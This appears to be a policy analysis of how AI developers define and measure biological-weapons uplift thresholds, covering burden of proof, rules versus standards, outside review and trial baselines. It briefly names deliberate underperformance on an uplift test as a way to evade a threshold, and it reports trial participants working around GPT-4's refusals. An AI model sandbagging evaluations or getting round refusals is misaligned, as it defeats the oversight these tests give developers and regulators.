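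Vague wording is harder to repair at this level. Researchers running a trial with novices can at least count how many finish a known task, but a new threat has no known answer to check results against, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the rules often prohibit testing actual threats. Developers have to use stand-ins, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. OpenAI describes all three new tests as exploratory, and their scores will reassure an outsider only if the company also says which score would have changed the rating.

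## The argument for broad terms and hedged findings

Developers tell critics who want the deciding score named in advance that they don't know it yet, and that any figure they picked now would probably be wrong. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be enough. It recommends instead that a developer whose model passes a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The developer chooses the tests and the reasoning. Anthropic hopes to make the recommendations more specific as the science improves.

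The best evidence for this position is Anthropic's experience with exact requirements. Its 2023 policy required staff to spend 1% of a model's computing budget on drawing out its abilities, and to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements, because nobody could say with confidence how large the margin should be. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them. The 2023 policy had also required stricter safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, partly so that some threshold would be in place. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not require those safeguards.

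The same October 2024 review also shows an advantage of exact rules. Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Outsiders could hold the company to account for these lapses only because the policy set a deadline and a number, which a requirement for a "strong argument" does not.

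Still, the exact wording of its policy bound Anthropic less than many readers thought. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Tests of a model may show that it is below a threshold, that it is above, or neither. In the unclear case the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so an unclear case ends in acquittal. With a new medicine the manufacturer bears it, so an unclear case keeps the drug off the market. A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" danger is treating its model like a new medicine. The reasoning goes like this:

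1. The developer sets a threshold and promises stronger safeguards for any model above it.
2. It gives the model fairly easy tests, which any model able to coach a beginner should pass.
3. If the model fails them, the developer can argue that it is below the threshold and needs no new safeguards.
4. If the model passes, the developer loses that argument. It still has no proof of danger, because a high score is ambiguous, as Ho and Berg argued.
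5. Because the burden lies with whoever claims that the model is safe, the developer adds the safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reasoned this way when they tightened their safeguards in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was in a "zone of ambiguity" on biology. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not argue strongly from those tests that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial to get a clearer answer, but it found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A developer that waited for proof of danger would therefore be adding safeguards to models it had already replaced.

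A smaller experiment shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The lack of uplift would be a reason to leave safeguards off if people had to prove danger before adding them. But if people had to prove safety first, eight participants would be far too few to be reassuring, and the internet-only group's good results would be slightly worrying, because they suggest that hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than many experts think.

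The case for acting without proof is that leaving out needed safeguards does far more harm than adding unneeded ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the burden of safeguards, in engineering work and wrongly blocked questions, is 1 unit, and that the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them is 100. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A developer that puts the chance at 2% and one that puts it at 60% would both add them, and both could truthfully report that they "cannot rule out" danger.

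The finding is therefore weaker than it sounds. It can be true even when the probability is small, and Anthropic placed biological risk from AI among "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios a few months after it first added the safeguards. The finding also depends on the quality of the tests, since a company that tests badly may be unable to rule out much. And once a company's models pass all the easy tests, the same finding will probably apply to every successor, so the public can't tell from it whether the newest model is slightly or far more capable than the last.

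Immature science only partly explains the ambiguity that outsiders see. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They thought outsiders could clearly interpret only these results, because the companies gave too little information about the rest. Publishing more of that information would not require new science.

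Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would move other companies and governments to act. But it accepts that the hedged finding persuades few people, writing that its own uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

The same arithmetic shows when a developer is likely to stop being cautious. If the response to a threshold cost 50 units instead of 1, as a long pause might, acting would be worthwhile only if the developer thought the model more likely dangerous than not, and the developer would have a strong motive to estimate a lower probability of danger. According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 was that higher thresholds could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. By contrast, Anthropic says it was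 able to add its biology safeguards at "reasonable costs", so doubt about whether the model was dangerous was enough reason to add them.

A developer does not necessarily apply the burden of proof it adopts in biology to its other thresholds. In the same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

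### Rules and standards

Legislators face the same choice between exact and general wording, and the classic economic analysis of it is Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what the law forbids. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a driver broke it. Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer beforehand, but drivers and courts can then apply them easily. Standards are easier to write, but drivers have to guess what they require, and courts have to work out the answer in each case. Rules therefore tend to cost less overall when similar cases come up often, and standards when cases are rare and unlike one another.

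The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's more basic biology threshold is a standard. A developer releases only a few major models a year, each differs from the last, and a test that was hard for one may be too easy for the next. On Kaplow's reasoning, that favours a standard. The balance could shift towards a rule if many developers shared one. GovAI counts twelve companies with frameworks of this kind, and if a single body wrote and updated a test for all of them, the same work would serve many more decisions.

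Precise wording can also be easier to evade, because people can often get round a rule by obeying its letter. Suppose "significantly help" meant that a model had to double the number of novices who complete a named laboratory task. A developer could train the model to do badly at that task. It could also recruit novices so capable that 60 in 100 succeed without the model, which would make doubling impossible. Anthropic's fivefold test for Claude Opus 4 may have had the same flaw by accident. An impartial judge applying the phrase "significantly help" without that definition could look at all the evidence, and so would notice either trick.

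The standard is harder to evade than the rule if an independent judge applies it. If the developer is the judge, the standard is probably easier to evade, since the developer can reach the verdict it wants without manipulating a trial.

A framework can also combine a number with a standard. OpenAI does roughly this with the indicative 80% mark for its High level, weighing the exact score alongside other evidence before it decides on a rating. An indicative mark leaves the decision to the company, but if a model passes the mark and the company still declares it safe, the company has to explain why.

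### The developer as judge

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy's wording. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors, have to approve a report only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rival models create risk anyway.

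Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund concluded in GovAI's analysis of the February version that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow, and they valued the Risk Reports because no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also suggested easy improvements, such as requiring the board to approve releases of models above a certain level of ability.

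More precise wording would not by itself solve the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* listed a quite exact goal, which was for the company to be at least as good by 1 January 2027 at finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic announced that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Readers could see the target and the date, but Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result itself.

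Anthropic warns in the policy that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Its own defence of broad terms therefore depends on outside judges, who have only begun to appear.

### What outside review adds

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore give novices a great deal of help with biological weapons without requiring a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April 2026, but it had not done so for the August report, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

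In a voluntary review, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim. METR did not have to show that the risk was high, because judging a "strong argument" only requires asking whether the argument is strong. METR also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

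METR examined the August report with much greater access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report understated how much Anthropic's work was speeding up. A company that assesses itself without outside review never has to publish such a disagreement.

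Outside reviewers also have limits. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. In the November assessment, redactions restricted what METR could publish about its estimates, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it uses the model access they provide.

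These reviews dealt with AI research and misalignment. Biology needs outside reviewers more, because so much of its evidence has to stay secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio among the company's evaluators. Under the same October announcement, a METR team got access close to an employee's.

Public changelogs are a weaker check. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, keeps the old versions, and lists the changes. Anyone can see that it reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026, so it can't soften the wording unnoticed. But the log doesn't show how staff apply the policy to a particular model. Courts make a vague standard firmer over time by publishing judgments that later courts follow, whereas Anthropic's policy does not bind the company to judge the next model as it judged the last.

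Anthropic now wants parts of this system in law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic had already circulated a draft bill in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, based on an independent evaluator's assessment. The blogger thezvi quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but rejects the draft, partly because it would override some state laws. Under such a law, judges would still have to decide what "dangerous" and "insufficient" mean, but in rulings that the public could read and later courts could follow.

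## Uplift compared with what

"Uplift" is the easiest of the four terms to turn into a formula. It compares a person's chance of completing a task with the AI system and a similar person's chance under the baseline, either as a difference or as a ratio:

- Uplift as a difference = chance of success with AI − chance of success under the baseline
- Uplift as a ratio = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success under the baseline

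If the AI changes nothing, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. (Some researchers report odds ratios, a different quantity that usually looks larger.)

The baseline appears in both formulas, so changing it changes the answer even if the model, the people and the task stay the same. In this invented example, 100 people attempt a written biology task with a new chatbot, and 30 succeed. The uplift depends on what a comparison group of 100 similar people has:

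| What the comparison group has | Successes in 100 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they already know | 3 | 27 points | 10 |
| Internet search | 20 | 10 points | 1.5 |
| A free model that anyone can download | 30 | 0 points | 1 |

A campaigner who says the chatbot makes people ten times as likely to succeed and a developer who says it makes no difference could both be right, because they use different baselines. The campaigner compares people using the chatbot with people working unaided, while the developer compares releasing this one chatbot with keeping it off the market.

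*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes a study in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored the plans. One group wrote its plans with an unreleased model. Two groups used a search engine, and one of these returned for a second day to improve its plans with the model. The researchers could compare plans written with the model against plans written with the search engine, and the improved plans against the same people's first drafts. In at least one of the four fields, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

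In the second comparison, any improvement that people would have made just by having more time counts as an effect of the model, because nobody had a second day with the search engine alone. The researchers reduced this problem by declaring uplift only if both comparisons showed it.

### The trials of 2024

Much of the early evidence about chatbots and biological weapons came from testers who tried to get dangerous information out of a model and reported whether they succeeded. These tests in effect compared the model with having no tools at all, which is unrealistic because anyone who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which the comparison group had internet access.

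OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone did the same five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific based each task on a different organism so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the tasks.

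In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI saw no improvement in innovation or speed, and people with GPT-4 found the tasks about as hard as people without it. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 for accuracy, a level OpenAI had chosen as a sign of concern.

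None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, since making many comparisons raises the chance of finding a large gap by luck. OpenAI said the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and warned that the trial had too few participants to detect anything but very large effects. Part of the gain in completeness may also be an artefact, because language models write long answers, while people searching the web don't note down every relevant detail they find.

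These scores can't show that GPT-4 helped experts more than students. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

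The internet was a stronger baseline than OpenAI had expected. Its staff found that a quick search turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips, and participants' search histories showed that even material on quite dangerous organisms was easier to find than the staff had thought. A comparison group that does better leaves less room for uplift.

RAND's study came out shortly before OpenAI's. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 15 small teams play attackers planning a biological attack. They randomly assigned teams to use the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models, and compared how viable the resulting plans were. Plans made with one model scored slightly below the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly above. According to the Amazon study, the p-value for the difference between the conditions was 0.64, which means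 that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

The RAND researchers concluded that language models did not increase access to information at that time. OpenAI thought it might have reached a slightly different conclusion because it had a larger sample, a different scoring system, individuals instead of teams, much shorter sessions and, for the experts, a model that didn't refuse. RAND had only fifteen cells, which used public models and ran into refusals.

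RAND tested the models of summer 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June of that year. The results show what those models added to the internet of the time, so they are not grounds for reassurance about the models of 2026. The trials are still useful as early examples of randomised comparisons, although the Amazon researchers wrongly list OpenAI's among assessments that had no control group.

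### What the companies compare with

Trials mostly use the internet as the baseline, but the companies' own thresholds mostly don't. For its High level in biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. The company also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. In the same framework, OpenAI measures AI's contribution to its own research against a 2024 baseline.

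OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses two baselines for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk tiers. A model belongs in the lowest tier if it gives "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and in the second if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. Publicly available information now includes answers from free chatbots, so a new model might add almost nothing to what is public and still add a great deal to the tools of 2021. It would then fit both tiers, and a cautious reader would pick the higher one. OpenAI could remove the overlap by using the 2021 baseline for both tiers.

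Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that give "uplift" to attackers with low to medium resources. A footnote explains that this is relative to a baseline without generative AI, but gives no year. This baseline differs slightly from OpenAI's because it includes the scientific papers, databases and instructional videos published since 2021, which someone in 2026 without generative AI would still have. If these have made laboratory work easier to learn, a comparison with 2021 could credit AI with some of that improvement.

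Anthropic includes AI in the baseline for its upper biology threshold. A model meets that threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds). A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Those models included GPT-4, so the treatment in OpenAI's trial is roughly Anthropic's baseline. A model could therefore give substantial uplift by OpenAI's standard and much less by Anthropic's.

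Anthropic gives no baseline in the definition of its lower threshold, which concerns known kinds of weapon, although its 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks as the baseline. Readers have to guess whether "significantly help" still means help beyond a search engine or now means help beyond a free chatbot. The answer has little effect on Anthropic's safeguards, which are already in place, but it would matter to anyone comparing Anthropic's claims with OpenAI's.

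### Comparison with a human expert

Many tests compare a model with a human expert, which measures the quality of the model's advice but not how much a person gains from it. Even excellent advice gives little uplift if the person could learn as much from a textbook.

The Amazon study compared the model with both a human expert and a search engine. Experts judged its teaching against that of someone with a doctorate in the subject and experience explaining it to non-experts. They rated it at least as good in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological cases and 19% of biological cases. Yet the researchers found uplift over the search engine that met their standard only in the radiological field.

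One possible explanation is that a search engine already leads to good chemistry instruction, but the study wasn't designed to test this. The researchers counted a model as expert-level if at least 10% of cases earned that rating, so it passed in all four fields. They concluded that such a model should be expected to give expert-level instruction, and did not separate the dangerous fields from the others. The developers later changed the model's training and filters, and it no longer crossed the thresholds when the tests were repeated.

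The person being helped can also be compared with an expert. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, students with GPT-4 did about as well on two of the five tasks as experts who had only the internet. Matching the experts shows a large effect only if the students would have been far behind without the model. Their average gain across all the tasks was only a quarter of a point, so they may not have been far behind on those two.

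A developer that reports only that its model "matches experts" has not made a claim about uplift. The result may still be worrying, especially for a task where good advice is scarce. Anthropic's upper threshold covers this situation, because it depends on whether a model can replace people whom a weapons team would struggle to recruit.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

OpenAI measures uplift against the tools of 2021, Anthropic against the models of 2023, and Google against a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, measured uplift grows as models improve, and once one model has passed a threshold, passing it no longer distinguishes the later releases that matter. A small company could release a mediocre model in 2026 that far exceeds the tools of 2021 but adds nothing to what people can already download.

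A rolling baseline changes as the technology does. It may be the developer's previous model, the best free model or whatever rivals sell. The danger is that each release can look harmless while the small increases compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes a novice 1.15 times as likely to succeed as the last one did, and that the developer treats anything under 1.2 as too small to matter. Ten releases in a row would pass, but 1.15 to the tenth power is about 4. If 10 novices in 100 succeeded before the first release, about 40 in 100 would succeed after the tenth. The developer could describe every release accurately and never have to disclose the fourfold rise.

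When Google updates a model, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable than the last version that went through a full assessment, rather than the last one it released. Small gains therefore add up until they trigger a new assessment, which uses the fixed baseline again. This works only if Google notices that the gains have added up. To check, it looks at things like the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may add short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. A narrow gain in biology might not show up on the general benchmarks.

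None of these three companies defines a biology threshold by comparison with freely downloadable models. Such models become relevant later, when a company decides which safeguards it needs. Google writes that if another company's public model has reached the same level and has weaker safeguards, releasing its own model is less likely to increase the risk. Google may also accept weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Kapoor and colleagues made the same marginal-risk argument about open models, but here the baseline is rivals' products. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is downloadable, because a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

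Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide the uplift they provide together. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and no safeguards. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because an attacker could use one of the other four, yet together the five may have made attacks much easier. The comparison helps one company decide whether to hold back on its own, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether all five should.

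If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If two companies both followed the last rule, neither could undercut the other. But a third developer with weak safeguards would allow both to lower theirs to just above its level, unless they judged that this would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

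The rolling baseline is usually more relevant to a decision about a single release, because it shows what that release would change. Measuring how much easier AI has made biological weapons since 2021 requires a fixed baseline. When only one of these figures is given, readers can easily mistake it for an answer to both questions.

### An internet without AI

OpenAI's trial already had to forbid its "internet only" group from using any generative AI, including the AI features that Google was then testing in its search engine. Anyone who broke the rule faced disqualification, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results to users across the United States, so someone who types a biology question into an ordinary search box may now read a language model's answer without having asked for one.

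Researchers have since had to block AI tools for comparison groups that use the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which novices in the comparison group could use resources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The team supplied participants' laptops and blocked language models on both the laptops and the network. Participants could read online forums but not post, and the team blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group said they had occasionally used AI tools. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

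Blocking chatbots' websites is easier than removing AI summaries, which appear on the same page as search results. Researchers have to filter the summaries out separately, and readers need to know whether they did. In the Amazon study, the comparison group had "a traditional search engine", which presumably means one without AI answers.

Even perfectly blocking the comparison group's access to AI doesn't recreate the internet of 2021. Searches now return some AI-written pages, and participants remember what they have learned from chatbots. Both would help the comparison group and make uplift look smaller. But around half of the students in OpenAI's trial used language models every day outside it, and people used to asking a chatbot may search badly without one. That would make the comparison group do worse and uplift look larger. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. OpenAI found no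 sign that earlier experience with language models affected accuracy scores in the trial, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

Internet access without AI is a reasonable stand-in for the fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, but a poor one for what an attacker has in 2026, because a real attacker can also use a free chatbot. A trial could cover both cases by adding a third group that can use any public tool, including AI. Comparing the group that has the new model with the group that has no AI would measure the effect of AI as a whole, and comparing it with the third group would measure what the new model adds. Recruiting the extra people would cost money, and the second comparison would probably need a larger trial, since the gap between two AI systems is likely to be smaller than the gap between AI and none.

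## How much help counts as meaningful

Once researchers have chosen a baseline, they can measure the gap between people who have a model and people who don't, but someone still has to decide how large a gap should trigger stronger safeguards. Developers and legislators mostly describe that threshold with a single word, such as "meaningful" or "significantly". Anthropic has also attached numbers to some of its trials, though these need almost as much interpretation as the words.

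### The wording in frameworks and laws

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own phrase for meaningful help, and Meta has two. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is High risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the attack scenarios Meta lists. It is Critical if releasing it could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. California's SB 53 counts "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon among the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

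| Source | Where the phrase applies | Words for enough help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices and known threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" them |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical training and known weapons | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, upper threshold | Well-resourced teams and novel weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
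| Google | Attackers with low to medium resources | "uplift" that results in "additional expected harm" |
| Meta | Any listed attack scenario | "substantially contribute" or "uniquely enable" |
| SB 53 | Legal definition of catastrophic risk | "expert-level assistance" |

"Meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially" are vague. "Enable" and "substitute" seem more precise, because they describe something that either happens or doesn't. OpenAI's phrase uses both "meaningful" and "enables". If novices could not have made a weapon before and now can, the help was obviously meaningful, so "meaningful" is redundant. It adds something only if "enables" has a looser sense, such as "makes it easier for".

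OpenAI comes closest to explaining "meaningful" in the examples in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model that gives step-by-step guidance with specific figures, or troubleshoots common failures without prompting, can still belong in the lowest tier. A model in the second tier gives information similar to what a person would get from talking to an expert. A non-specialist would struggle to find this information elsewhere, and it makes troubleshooting "accurate and successful". Successful troubleshooting is a sensible boundary, but a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed it without watching someone act on the model's advice.

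Google judges help by its result, "additional expected harm at severe scale", and does not say how much help is enough. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, with invented figures, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, expected deaths would rise from 10 a year to 20. This measure captures what people ultimately care about, because a tiny rise in the chance of a huge attack can matter more than a large rise in test scores. But read literally, "additional" covers any increase at all, and no trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack.

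In April 2026 Google added a lower level, for uplift that creates a "material risk" of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated at the same time, explains that this level should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. A year earlier, OpenAI had dropped its Low and Medium levels. Google's definition uses "significant" to describe the harm, whereas Anthropic's uses it to describe the help.

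Read literally, Meta's "uniquely enable" sets a very high bar. If two companies release equally capable models, neither model is the only way to carry out the attack. "Substantially contribute" avoids this problem because a model can do so without being the only source of help. For novel biological agents, Meta also has a scenario in which a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" its work. That phrase could cover a group that would have succeeded a year later without the model. A trial that records only whether people succeed would miss this kind of help.

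The phrase in SB 53 describes the quality of the advice, and the Amazon study suggests that expert-level advice doesn't always bring much uplift over a search engine. The law narrows the phrase by covering only cases where a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. OpenAI repeats those words in the framework it wrote to comply with the law, and they again raise the question of how much help is enough.

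The same framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, describes the risk from these weapons as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. An AI system lowers barriers if it lets more people make a known weapon, and increases impact if it lets an existing weapons programme make something deadlier. A trial in which beginners attempt a known task can detect lower barriers but not greater impact.

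### "Significant" in statistics and in ordinary speech

"Significant" causes extra confusion because it has a separate meaning in statistics. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In ordinary speech, a significant difference is one that matters. The number of people in a trial affects whether a difference is statistically significant, but not whether it matters.

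Two invented trials show the difference between statistical significance and a significant amount of help. In the first, 21% of 20,000 people with a model succeed, compared with 20% of 20,000 people with only the internet. The difference is statistically significant, although few people would call one percentage point a significant amount of help. In the second, 5 of 10 people succeed with the model and 2 of 10 succeed without it. The success rate is more than twice as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. The result is not statistically significant, but anyone worried about weapons would still want a bigger trial.

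Most published trials of biological uplift are closer in size to the second of these, so a finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't show that the uplift was too small to matter. Anthropic avoids the confusion in its 2025 post on biological risk by writing "statistically significant" in full when it refers to an earlier study that found no such difference.

"Significantly help" in Anthropic's policy must be meant in the ordinary sense, not the statistical one. Otherwise, a developer could push a model over the threshold by recruiting more study participants, or keep it under by recruiting fewer, without any change in the model's abilities. A p-value can show that some help is probably real, but someone still has to judge whether the amount matters.

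### Anthropic's cut-offs for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tried to express that judgement as a number for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the trial in *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

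Besides its fivefold mark for significant additional risk, Anthropic had a lower one. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, it considered the risk acceptable if the ratio between the groups' scores was 2.8 or less. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which the primer gives as an uplift of 2.53 times. (The figure of about 2.5 is therefore the result of the trial and not the cut-off.)

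The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" and released the model under its stricter safeguards. If Anthropic had treated 2.8 as a strict cutoff, this trial would have given it no reason to add those safeguards.

The caution was reasonable, because the trial could not measure the ratio precisely. The primer gives both averages with a range of 13 points either side. If those ranges are margins of error, the internet-only group's true average could be from 12% to 38%, and the other group's from 50% to 76%. The ratio could then be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, although both extremes are unlikely because the two averages would have to be off in opposite directions. One participant could also have changed the outcome. In a group of nine, a single plan that scores 80% instead of 20% raises the average by almost 7 points, which is about the gap between 63% and the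 70% needed for a ratio of 2.8.

The ratio also compares scores, not chances of success. Someone whose plan earns 63% of the marks isn't two and a half times as likely to succeed as someone whose plan earns 25%. One fatal mistake can ruin a plan that earns marks on every other step. Anthropic therefore also counted "critical failures", and reported that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them. It called such text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

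A ratio can be useful to a developer because nobody knows how often real attackers would succeed without AI. If the developer assumes the ratio carries over to real attacks, it can estimate that a model would multiply that unknown rate by 2.5. A difference of 38 points cannot carry over in the same way to a rate that may be far below 1%. But it is doubtful that the ratio carries over either, because it depends heavily on how well the comparison group does.

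### A strong comparison group limits the ratio

No score can exceed 100%, so even if everyone with the model produces perfect work, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the comparison group's score. That limit is 2 when the comparison group scores 50% and 4 when it scores 25%, which is why Ho and Berg objected to Anthropic's fivefold mark.

This matters most in trials with experts, whose unaided scores are higher. Anthropic began to run such trials for its upper biology threshold, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes one in virology, in which people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. That trial and the one for Opus 4 had different participants and tasks, so the lower ratio doesn't show that Opus 4.5 helped people less than Opus 4, which had a ratio of 2.53. A ratio also leaves out the scores behind it, so 1.97 could mean a rise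 from 20% to 39% or from 50% to nearly 99%.

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. That is a ratio of 1.7 and a difference of 27 percentage points. Perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 2.7, so Anthropic's old threshold of 2.8 would have classed the model as acceptable however much it helped.

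*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives different scores for a virology trial, 0.27 for the comparison group and 0.68 for the highest-scoring condition. These scores give a ratio of 2.5 and a limit of 3.7. They may come from a different trial or from different conditions in the same one. The scores with the model are almost the same in both sets of figures (0.64 and 0.68), so nearly all the difference between a ratio of 1.7 and one of 2.5 comes from the comparison group's scores.

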